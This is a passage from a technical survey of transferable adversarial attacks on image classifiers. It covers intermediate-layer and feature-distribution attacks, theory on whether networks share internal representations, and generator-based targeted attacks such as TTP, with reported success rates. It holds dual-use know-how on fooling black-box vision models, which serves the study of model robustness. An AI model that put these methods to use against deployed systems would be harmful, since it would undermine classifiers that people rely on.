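Huang and colleagues also attacked ImageNet models using Inception-v3 as the source model, with a budget of about 15 levels. An attack that randomly resizes the picture at each step left Inception-v4 with 50.2% accuracy, and ILAP reduced this to 26.7%. ILAP improved less on TAP, an attack that combines cross-entropy with disruption at every layer, lowering accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3%.

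All these guides come from attacks on class scores. Moving the source model's boundaries would change the guide that I-FGSM produces, which would change ILAP's perturbation. ILAP therefore depends indirectly on the source model's boundaries. Its success shows that a class-score attack can find a useful direction but not go far enough along it in feature space.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every step of the first attack instead of only its final picture. Let $d_t$ be the shift in activations after step $t$ and $J_t$ the source model's loss at that point. They fit a linear rule that predicts the loss from the shift,

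$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{t=0}^{p} (w\cdot d_t - J_t)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

and then maximise $w^*\cdot(F_l(x') - F_l(x))$. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. When it is very large, $w^*$ points in the same direction as $\sum_t J_t d_t$, the sum of all the shifts weighted by their losses. With only the last step in the sum, the method reduces to ILAP.

On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 79.55% with the best finite penalty and 79.38% with an infinite one, so the regression adds almost nothing beyond a weighted sum of the steps. Li and colleagues used the infinite penalty in their main tests. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) from a ResNet-50 source, averaged over ten other ImageNet models, with a budget of about 8 levels.

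| Attack that supplies the guide | Alone | With ILAP | With Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 |
| PGD | 29.01 | 57.64 | 60.79 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85 | 54.36 | 57.54 |
| TAP | 42.88 | 62.93 | 64.21 |

Used alone, MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM, but it provides a worse guide. With a budget of about 26 levels, the two feature methods perform almost equally, at 94.89% and 95.08%, while plain I-FGSM reaches 55.34%.

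Plain I-FGSM must have taken more than twelve steps here, so it was not limited to ten. It moved each pixel one level per step, and its success rate still rose when the budget grew from about 13 levels to 26. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that more steps helped plain I-FGSM, contrary to what Naseer and colleagues saw on Inception-v3. Naseer and colleagues define I-FGSM with a stride that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which may explain part of the difference. As a guide for ILAP, however, I-FGSM worked best after about ten steps and worse after a hundred, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the later steps overfit to the source model.

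### Weighting features by their effect on the class score

Disruption treats every activation alike, though many have little to do with the object in the picture. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives each activation a weight equal to its effect on the correct class's logit $z_y$, and then lowers the weighted sum:

$$w_j = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_{l,j}}, \qquad \min_{x'} \sum_j w_j\, F_{l,j}(x')$$

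The method averages the weights over many copies of the picture with random pixels removed, so that the weights depend less on details of that picture. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) recalculates the weights as the attack changes the picture, because weights computed for the clean picture become outdated.

The formula looks like a feature-level objective, but a first-order approximation shows what it does to the logit:

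$$z_y(x') \approx z_y(x) + \sum_j w_j\,\big(F_{l,j}(x') - F_{l,j}(x)\big)$$

Only the terms with $F_{l,j}(x')$ depend on the perturbed image, so minimising the weighted sum is the same as minimising this approximation of the logit. The attack therefore targets the class score, but replaces the layers above $l$ with a linear approximation. Like the logit objective, it doesn't compare classes, so it doesn't use the position of the decision boundary.

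Li and colleagues' weights $w^*$ have a similar role, since they predict the source model's loss from its activations. These methods still use the class score, so ignoring it can't explain any transfer advantage over I-FGSM. The averaging may remove directions that work only for one image or one step, and the linear rule doesn't follow every nonlinearity in the source model's upper layers.

### Steering towards a target class

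A targeted attack has to specify where the activations should go. In the Activation Attack, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use a single picture $x_t$ of the target class:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|F_l(x') - F_l(x_t)\|_2$$

The attack takes $x_t$ from a small library of pictures of the target class, using the one whose activations are furthest from those of the starting picture. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 18 pixel levels and ResNet-50 as the target model, it reached the target class 75.13% of the time with DenseNet-121 as the source model, compared with 42.53% for targeted MI-FGSM. With VGG19 as the source model, the rates were 55.64% and 37.72%.

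On ImageNet, the attack mostly failed to make target models predict the chosen class. With DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, its targeted success rate was 2.57%, compared with 2.25% for MI-FGSM. But ResNet-50 misclassified 80.58% of the same images, compared with 47.75% for MI-FGSM, so the attack had disrupted the target model's features without steering them to the chosen class.

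Inkawhich and colleagues designed the attack on the assumption that two models trained on similar data have similar boundaries, and that their classes lie in similar directions from one another in feature space. They say the attack failed on ImageNet because this assumption doesn't hold well for the less accurate ImageNet models. The attack therefore depends on the models having similar regions for the target class, just as a class-score attack does. A single picture also describes a class poorly, and TTP avoids this weakness by matching a whole population of pictures.

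FDA replaces the single picture with the small classifier described earlier, which estimates the probability $p_l(t \mid x')$ that the activations at layer $l$ come from the target class $t$. Its strongest version adds a disruption term:

$$\max_{x'} \; p_l(t \mid x') + \eta\,\frac{\|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_2}{\|F_l(x)\|_2}$$

Inkawhich and colleagues tested FDA over all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ε = 16 and ten steps. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, targeted success was 0.6% for PGD, 2.2% for targeted MI-FGSM, 18.1% for FDA without the disruption term and 30.9% for FDA with it. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the same four attacks reached 0.5%, 2.9%, 12.6% and 24.3%.

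The gain from disruption is surprisingly large given that its weight $\eta$ was only one millionth. A term that small probably matters mainly once the small classifier is almost certain and its own gradient has nearly vanished. The gradient of cross-entropy on the source model's output fades in the same way, so part of FDA's advantage may come from continuing to change the input after the class probability has saturated.

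If shared features were the main reason for the gains, targeted attacks should benefit most, but the results only partly fit this prediction. The Activation Attack improved targeted success far more than untargeted success on CIFAR-10 and did the reverse on ImageNet. FDA improved both by a lot. When attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it raised targeted success by 29 points over MI-FGSM and the overall error rate by 36.

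### Several layers, and the class score again

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, apply FDA to several layers at once and optionally add the source model's own cross-entropy $J$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{l} \lambda_l\left[p_l(t \mid x') + \eta\,\frac{\|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_2}{\|F_l(x)\|_2}\right] - \gamma\,J(x', t)$$

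The weights $\lambda_l$ sum to one, and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the class score. The table gives targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16 after ten steps, each computed from 75,000 attacks. It leaves out transfers between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 because Inkawhich and colleagues used that pair to choose the layers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to MobileNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to MobileNet-V2 |
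|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| FDA, one layer | 13.6 | 7.1 | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| FDA, one layer, plus cross-entropy | 24.9 | 13.2 | 32.7 | 16.9 |
| FDA, five layers | 31.0 | 15.1 | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| FDA, five layers, plus cross-entropy | 43.5 | 22.9 | 48.0 | 24.4 |

Adding the class score improved every entry, whereas it should have made them worse if following the source model's boundaries only wasted the pixel budget. Cross-entropy alone is by far the weakest attack in the table, so the class score seems to help when other terms keep the attack from depending on it entirely. Inkawhich and colleagues added it because single-layer FDA often failed to produce the target class even on the source model. This happened because the small classifier at the best layer agreed poorly with the source model's output.

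In a second experiment, using the class score reduced transfer between two models with very different label sets. The source model was an ordinary ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, and the target was a DenseNet-121 trained to sort a subset of ImageNet into 15 broad categories. Five-layer FDA succeeded 45.5% of the time without cross-entropy and 36.3% with it. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two models' boundaries were too different for the source model's to be relevant. This result supports the objection to class boundaries, but the boundary information was useful between two 1,000-class ImageNet models, where researchers usually test the claim.

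Attacking multiple layers of one model using FDA with cross-entropy also beat a class-score attack on an ensemble of up to five source models in nearly every test. Adding a model related to the target, such as VGG-19 when the target was VGG-16, usually improved the ensemble attack the most.

### Why the layer matters

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), an early version of Huang and colleagues' work, proposes that different models have similar low-level features and begin to diverge at some layer. If so, the attacker should choose the latest layer whose features most models still share.

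Attacks on early layers often cause errors, but rarely the intended ones. With FDA, small changes in an early layer grew as they passed through the target model, but not in the direction of the target class. Early-layer features may be widely shared, but they don't yet separate classes such as fire trucks and minivans.

Late layers have the opposite problem, as there is good evidence that their features are more specific to the source model. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the predictions of their small classifiers with the source model's own output on 500 pictures. Agreement was low in early layers and began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best. Attacks on the last layers also changed the source model's late features strongly but didn't have the same effect on the target. These results don't show that middle layers match between models.

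Huang and colleagues found a similar split on ResNet-18. ILAP harmed the source model most when it used the last of the network's four stages, cutting accuracy to 1.8%. Using the third stage left the source model with 7.6% accuracy but transferred best to all three other networks. They think this is because very little nonlinear computation remains after the last stage, so pushing the features in a straight line there fits the source model's boundary closely and other models' boundaries less well. To test this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet-18. Transfer from late layers fell less steeply when nonlinear functions followed the new layers than when the layers were purely linear.

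They also found that, in later layers, the shift caused by I-FGSM was closer in direction to the shift caused by a perturbation that fooled all four test models. Later layers therefore guide ILAP better, until overfitting to the source model outweighs this advantage.

The best single layer for FDA was also in the third of four stages, on both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. The best layer for disruption on VGG-16 was in the third of five blocks. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which uses disrupted images to train a defence, also found that this VGG layer transferred best. It describes earlier layers as too low-level and later ones as too specific to the labels. But the Activation Attack worked best from one of DenseNet-121's deepest layers on CIFAR-10, and from early and middle layers on ImageNet.

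### Choosing a layer without the target

An attacker who chooses the layer by testing on the target model is making queries that go uncounted. This is a fair objection to any result that reports only the best layer. Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid the problem.

Huang and colleagues choose the layer using only the source model. They run ILAP once for each layer and, in each run, measure the ratio of its shift to the guide's shift at every layer. They pick the latest layer at which an ILAP attack still produces a peak in this ratio. With I-FGSM guides, target accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher than with the best layer found by testing on the targets. The rule was less reliable with guides from the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the gap reached 7.3 points.

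The other method is to test the layers on two models the attacker already has, using one as the source and the other as a stand-in for the unknown target. Inkawhich and colleagues found that success varied with the layer in almost the same way whichever target they used. The results for VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 in the table support this, because the layers were chosen by testing on other models. All the networks were convolutional, though, so the choice of layer might not carry over to a vision transformer.

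The choice of layer may also matter less for untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues tried each of the first thirteen layers of a VGG-19 source model, and even the worst layer beat plain I-FGSM on the target models they plotted.

### Labelled data, VGG sources and short baselines

FDA needs a separate small classifier for each target class and layer. Inkawhich and colleagues trained theirs on the ImageNet training set, which an attacker who has only a pretrained model can't do. The Activation Attack needs only a few images of the target class, and disruption needs none, but neither produces good targeted transfer on ImageNet.

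Inkawhich and colleagues reply that the labelled pictures their method requires needn't come from the target's training data. They built two 15-class datasets that shared ten categories but no pictures, so that "bird" covered different species in each. Five-layer FDA with cross-entropy transferred from a ResNet-50 trained on one dataset to a DenseNet-121 trained on the other 63.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% for targeted MI-FGSM. When both models were trained on the same data, the rates were 78.5% and 21.4%.

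Results from VGG sources appear to conflict. In a ten-class test, targeted FDA attacks from VGG19 succeeded 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 34% from DenseNet-121 and 18% from ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG19's hidden features separate the classes less clearly, and that attacks from VGG19 changed the other networks' features about half as much. Yet Naseer and colleagues preferred VGG for disruption because ResNet and Inception networks didn't allow enough distortion.

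Much of this is probably because disruption needs features that are easy to move, while steering needs features that separate the target class from the others. TTP reached 27.18% on ResNet-152 with VGG19 as the source, so VGG19 can support targeted attacks. FDA's weak result therefore seems to come from the combination of method and source model.

A harder objection is that the targeted class-score baselines had only ten steps. Inkawhich and colleagues ran one test with 200 steps, starting from random noise with no limit on the change to each pixel. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, PGD with cross-entropy reached the target class 10.1% of the time and four-layer FDA with cross-entropy reached it 65.8% of the time, so more steps alone did not close the gap. But a longer run doesn't prevent the cross-entropy gradient from fading, and neither FDA study compares the method with the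 logit loss, which avoids that problem.

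## Whether different models share internal representations

FDA and similar attacks change the source model's hidden features and rely on the target's features changing in much the same way. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's representations, meaning its hidden activations, mostly fail on other models. Their finding may not apply to FDA and other feature-level attacks, because they perturb the activations directly, while those attacks change the image.

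### Two networks that compute the same function

Their proof starts with a network A that turns a picture $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ activations and computes a single score from it, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Network B holds the same information in different coordinates and has output weights that compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

Here $Q$ can be any invertible matrix. It might just reorder the activations, so that A's third activation is B's fortieth. The two matrices cancel in B's score:

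$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = (Q^{\top} w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A and B therefore give every picture the same score, including every altered picture, and any perturbation of the input transfers perfectly.

If the attacker instead adds a vector $d$ to the activations, A's score changes by $w \cdot d$ and B's by $w \cdot (Qd)$. These changes are equal for every $d$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, which an arbitrary $Q$ will not satisfy. In the reordering example, the attacker changes the third activation, which represents something else in B.

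Gupta and colleagues then take $Q$ to be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the attacker may add a vector of limited Euclidean length, the best attack on A points along $w$. The transfer ratio is B's change in score divided by A's:

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends $w$ in a random direction, so

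$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{H}, \qquad \mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 512$, the width of ResNet18's last hidden layer, the typical size of $R$ is about 0.035. The attack moves B's score about 3.5% as far as A's, and half the time in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues write that the harm falls exponentially with $H$, but by their own formula its average size falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$. It is the chance of strong transfer that falls exponentially:

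$$\Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 512 activations, the chance that B's score moves at least a fifth as far as A's, in either direction, is below one in ten thousand.

### The experiment with ten ResNet18 networks

To test this on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 pictures of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign them all to a chosen target class. They added the perturbation either to the pictures or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks at a time and capped the change to any value at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0.

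Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations worked on the source networks but mostly failed on new ones, although those at layer 1 occasionally transferred in part. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the networks' representations have diverged less that early. Neither a larger budget nor optimising on more networks improved transfer, though the larger budget did make the attack stronger on the source networks.

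The failure of the larger ensembles is consistent with the proof. In the earlier example, averaging over eight source models helped because they all used the shared feature $s$. If every network has its own random coordinates, the activations have no shared direction that averaging could recover, so a vector fitted to seven networks is still arbitrary in the coordinates of the eighth.

The success of the image perturbations is weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues don't give the scale of their budgets, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is four times the usual 16/255. All ten networks also had the same architecture. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, reports that activation attacks fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers too. In Gupta and colleagues' language-model experiments, perturbations of internal vectors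 failed on independently developed models but worked between models fine-tuned from the same starting point. An attacker who has the image encoder that the target was built on may have a similar advantage.

### Why this does not refute feature-level objectives

Under the proof's assumptions, models A and B agree on every image, however the attacker produced it. A feature-level attack still works by changing the image, so it transfers perfectly, even if the two models' activations are never matched up.

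The proof still isn't evidence for feature-level attacks, because it assumes two networks that compute the same function. Real classifiers don't, as the hole in VGG-16's "anemone fish" region showed. The experiment is also inconclusive, since Gupta and colleagues didn't try a feature-level objective on the pictures. FDA uses one, and in the tests by Inkawhich and colleagues it transferred far better than targeted MI-FGSM.

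The source model's coordinates can still affect which perturbation the attacker finds. Let $\Delta = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ be the shift in A's activations when the attacker changes $x$ to $x'$. B's activations shift by $Q^{-1}\Delta$, and the squared length of that shift is

$$\|Q^{-1}\Delta\|^2 = \Delta^{\top}(QQ^{\top})^{-1}\Delta$$

If $Q$ is a rotation, $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so the length is the same in both networks. An attack that pushes activations as far as possible from those of the clean picture therefore ranks all candidate pictures identically on A and B. So does the Activation Attack, which minimises the distance to the activations of a picture of the target class. For a general $Q$, the lengths differ, and the rankings may differ too.

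Suppose network A has two activations, each with an output weight of 1. One perturbation shifts them by (3, 0) and another by (0, 1), so the score changes by 3 or by 1. In network B, the second activation is five times as large and has a fifth of the weight. The same perturbations shift B's activations by (3, 0) and (0, 5), but still change its score by 3 and 1. An attacker who maximises the shift in activations therefore picks the first perturbation when the source model is A and the second when it is B. The second changes the score less on both networks, so the attack from B is weaker because of the perturbation chosen, not because that perturbation transfers poorly.

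This kind of rescaling can occur in ordinary networks. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying such a unit's input by five and dividing its outgoing weights by five leaves the network's output unchanged.

The table applies the same algebra to the objectives described so far. It shows whether an attacker using each objective would find the same perturbation after a change of coordinates that leaves the source model's output unchanged.

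| Objective | Rotation | Any invertible $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or logit loss | Same | Same |
| Activations weighted by their effect on the logit | Same | Same |
| Euclidean distance from the clean picture or to a target-class picture | Same | Can differ |
| ILAP's dot product with a guide | Same | Can differ |
| Weakening strong activations and strengthening weak ones | Can differ | Can differ |

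Class-score attacks have an advantage here because they depend only on the function the source model computes. A feature-level attacker could get the same advantage by replacing the Euclidean length with $\Delta^{\top}C^{-1}\Delta$, which is the same for every invertible $Q$. Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on ordinary pictures. However, this quantity magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may be mostly noise.

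Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a reason to keep the ordinary length. They found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Euclidean distances between pictures depend mainly on these components, so they are also similar across networks. Training therefore doesn't seem to produce an arbitrary $Q$ from among all the matrices that would leave the output unchanged.

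### Similarity scores as predictors of transfer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed the score that most of this research uses, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Run the same $n$ pictures through two networks, and put the activations of a chosen layer of each into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per picture and the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

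where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both networks find the same pairs of pictures similar. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it, but a general $Q$ does.

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change CKA, so two networks that differ only by a random rotation have a CKA of exactly 1. Yet a vector added to their activations has a transfer ratio near zero, so CKA can't predict whether activation attacks will transfer. It is better suited to feature-level attacks on the input image, because rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances between features either.

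Even so, CKA has not proved a good predictor of transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* compared 20 convolutional networks and found no attack whose success correlated consistently with similarity across all of them. A decision tree given the similarity scores and each network's number of layers predicted success closely for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but those attacks succeeded about 93% of the time (with a standard deviation of 3 points), so always guessing the average would also have come close. The success rates also look odd, because targeted PGD transferred more often than untargeted PGD (75% against 46%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

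In the same comparison, similarity was highest in early layers, fell in the middle of the networks and rose a little near the end. FDA and ILAP worked best from layers in the third of four stages, so the most similar layers are not the best to attack. One possible reason is that CKA compares whole representations, whereas a targeted attack only requires a match in the directions that lead to the target class. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on different datasets learned similar early layers but not similar later ones. Without the target model's training data, an attacker's source model may therefore resemble the target model mainly in the layers that are least useful for steering inputs towards a class.

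*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also chooses CKA for comparing convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (2023) provides more encouraging evidence. It modifies a class-score attack to draw more on the largest component of the source model's features. With Inception-v3 as the source, this change made the source and target features more similar on adversarial images and improved transfer to ResNet-152 and VGG-16. However, the causation could run the other way. When an attack transfers, both models may predict the same wrong class, and that alone could make their late features more alike.

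*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han et al., 2022) measures how similar two models are by how well attacks transfer between them. For each pair among 69 ImageNet classifiers, the researchers ran untargeted PGD in both directions on images that both models classified correctly, averaged the two error rates and took the logarithm. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, affected the score most. Because the score is itself a measure of transfer, it can't explain why attacks transfer, and the averaging hides any difference between the two directions.

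### Training networks to have different features

Correlations like these don't show whether shared features cause transfer. A more direct test is to use training to change how much two models share (light adversarial training may increase it). Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and found that a linear map plus a constant shift converted one network's late features almost exactly into the other's. This held for both clean and adversarial images, regardless of how far apart the two networks' weights were.

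They then trained pairs with a penalty on this linear relationship. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* writes the penalty out. Apart from a small constant for stability, it is

$$\log SS_{\text{total}} - \log SS_{\text{res}} = -\log(1 - R^2)$$

In this formula, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one network's features explained by the best linear prediction from the other network's features. The sums of squares $SS_{\text{total}}$ and $SS_{\text{res}}$ measure the total variation and the variation left after that prediction. The penalty rises steeply as $R^2$ approaches 1, which pushes the networks to extract different information.

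Transfer fell considerably and accuracy on clean images barely changed, although the benefit shrank as the perturbations grew. This is the best evidence here that shared features cause transfer. However, Wiedeman and Wang used one-step and PGD attacks on the ordinary classification loss, so their result doesn't favour feature-level objectives. Shared features between two models are not in themselves a reason to stop using class scores.

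Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an account of how the sharing arises. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must store them in overlapping directions, so changing one feature disturbs others. In a linear network with encoder $W_e$ and class vectors $w_j$ and $w_k$, the input perturbation that best moves a picture from class $j$ to class $k$ is

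$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Rotating the hidden features and the class vectors together leaves $\delta$ unchanged. What matters is how the classes' directions overlap with one another.

One experiment compressed seven classes into two dimensions and trained networks from different random starts, each more than 95% accurate. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When inputs were active in pairs, the rate was 33%. When the classes were placed on a fixed circle and neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, up to rotation, and the rate was 98%. In this small task, at least, good accuracy didn't guarantee transfer, and correlations in the training data largely determined how similar the networks' representations were.

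Vision transformers trained on four sets of photographs also arranged their classes consistently, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 across random seeds in the pattern of overlap between class vectors. Stevinson and colleagues didn't measure transfer between these transformers, which all had the same architecture, so the link to transfer on photographs remains an inference.

The formula for $\delta$ also bears on the premise that boundaries vary more between models than features do. In this linear setting, the arrangement of the class features determines the direction of the class boundary, because $w_k - w_j$ is perpendicular to that boundary. Two networks with the same arrangement will therefore have the same boundary direction. Features could still vary less than boundaries in the middle layers of a deep network, where the layers above can introduce further differences, but neither CKA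 scores nor correlations between late features establish that they do.

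## Generators that match the distribution of a target class

An attacker can also train a generator, a network that takes any image and returns an altered version in a single pass. After training, the attacker needs no more gradients. Naseer and colleagues used this design for TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations), an attack based on their argument against relying on class boundaries. TTP reaches far higher targeted success rates than the iterative attacks they compared it with. But two older generators that learn from ordinary class scores also far outperform those attacks, so TTP's objective can't fully explain its success.

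### Two generators trained on class scores

The older of the two is GAP, which Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. The generator receives a picture and outputs a perturbation, which GAP scales to fit the budget and adds to the picture. A pretrained source model then classifies the result, $x'$. The source model's weights stay fixed, and backpropagation carries the gradient through it to the generator's weights. To reach a target class $t$, the generator learns to minimise

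$$\log J(x', t)$$

over a large set of pictures, where $J$ is the source model's cross-entropy. The gradient of $\log J$ is the gradient of $J$ divided by $J$, so it doesn't fade as the attack succeeds, unlike the gradient of plain cross-entropy.

With a perturbation budget of 10 levels, GAP made its source model, Inception-v3, predict the target class 89.1% of the time on average over ten classes, taking 0.28 milliseconds per perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators to output one fixed pattern for all images. Those patterns succeeded 52.0% of the time and contained shapes resembling the target class. A generator that learns only from class scores can therefore learn something about what a class looks like.

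Their transfer tests covered only untargeted attacks with a fixed pattern. Patterns trained on VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 89.6% on VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152, while patterns trained on ResNet-152 had a rate of only 31.9% on VGG-16.

The other older generator is CDA, from Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. For untargeted attacks, it replaces cross-entropy with a relativistic version that compares the perturbed picture with the clean one. Write $z_k$ for the source model's logits on the clean picture, $z'_k$ for those on the perturbed picture, and $y$ for the correct label. The generator maximises

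$$-\log \frac{e^{z'_y - z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z'_k - z_k}}$$

Suppose a perturbation hasn't yet changed the cat picture's logits of 5, 3 and 0. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the cat logit has a size of only 0.12, because the model is already confident. In the relativistic version, all three logit differences are zero, so the size is 0.67. With ResNet-152 as the source model, switching to the relativistic loss raised the share of flipped labels by 7 to 9 percentage points on each of four other networks.

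In the earlier thought experiment, adding a constant to one class's logit on every picture moves the source model's boundaries for that class. The constant cancels out of $z'_k - z_k$, so the relativistic loss compares classes without depending on where the boundaries lie. Its better transfer fits the narrower reading of Naseer and colleagues' claim, that the trouble is boundaries sitting in different places, but the stronger gradient explains the result equally well.

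For targeted attacks, CDA's published loss is instead the sum of the cross-entropy for the target class on the perturbed image and the cross-entropy for the correct label on the clean image. The generator can't influence the second term, so the loss as written trains the generator exactly as the first term alone would. Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe the relativistic loss as a way to improve targeted transfer.

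### TTP step by step

Naseer and colleagues use the same generator architecture as GAP and CDA and change what it learns from. For the target class "fire truck", one round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary pictures and an equally large batch of fire trucks. The ordinary pictures come from a pool of 50,000 ImageNet training images, and the fire trucks from a pool of 1,300.
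2. Make an altered copy of each ordinary picture by randomly rotating, cropping or flipping it, or by changing its colours.
3. Pass the pictures and the copies through the generator, which outputs images with no limit on the change.
4. Blur these outputs slightly with a fixed 3×3 filter, then clip them so that every pixel value lies within ε of the picture or copy that went in.
5. Run the clipped images and the fire trucks through the frozen source model and apply softmax to its outputs.
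6. Compute three losses, add them up and adjust the generator's weights.

The first loss compares outputs in pairs. Write $p_i$ for the source model's output on the $i$-th perturbed picture, $q_i$ for its output on the $i$-th fire truck, and $N$ for the batch size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i) + D_{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_i)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so TTP adds the values for both orders. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$, has the same form but uses the perturbed copies. It pushes the generator towards patterns that survive a rotation or a crop. Naseer and colleagues expect such patterns to also survive processing by an unknown network.

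The third loss, $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$, compares how similar the outputs are to one another. TTP computes the cosine similarity between every perturbed picture and every perturbed copy in the batch, and between every pair of fire trucks. It applies softmax to each row of both tables and penalises the difference, again with the divergence in both directions. If a batch has four unrelated pictures, each with a similarity of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the others, softmax turns each row into 48% for the picture's own copy and about 17% for each of the others. If real fire trucks have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, their rows are nearly even, at 27% and 24%. The loss therefore pushes the perturbed pictures to resemble one another about as much as real fire trucks do.

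### An average fire truck

TTP's first loss is only loosely "distribution matching", because it rewards a compromise between the target-class examples. TTP pairs each picture with a random fire truck, and the generator has no information about which one. For the $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ term alone, the best output is exactly the average of the source model's outputs on fire trucks. For the other term alone, it is the geometric average, rescaled to sum to one. A generator would therefore do well on this loss if it made the source model give the same average output for every perturbed picture, although real fire trucks vary.

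With a labelled source model, this loss therefore differs from GAP's mainly because its target is an average of this kind instead of 100% fire truck. Both methods learn from class scores, but TTP also needs 1,300 sorted pictures of the target class.

### Success rates at a budget of 16

The table shows the percentage of images for which each attack reached the target class, with ε = 16. The figures are averages over ten target classes, with about 50,000 ImageNet validation images for each. DIM is MI-FGSM with random resizing of the image at each step.

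| Source and target model | DIM | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 to DenseNet-121 | 3.10 | 16.19 | 16.26 | 45.77 |
| VGG19 to WideResNet-50-2 | 1.29 | 7.78 | 8.35 | 32.63 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 9.06 | 47.85 | 54.28 | 68.72 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 15.47 | 71.72 | 73.57 | 81.64 |

TTP beats DIM by 66 points when attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and GAP alone accounts for 56 of those points. GAP uses class scores, as DIM does, so most of this gain seems to come from training a generator. With VGG19 as the source model, TTP beats DIM by 43 points on DenseNet-121. GAP accounts for only 13 of those points, and TTP's own additions account for the rest.

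One likely reason that training helps is that a generator's single set of weights must produce patterns that work on tens of thousands of pictures, which leaves little room to exploit the quirks of any one picture. Averaging over several source models has a similar benefit, because it limits how much an attack can exploit the quirks of any one model.

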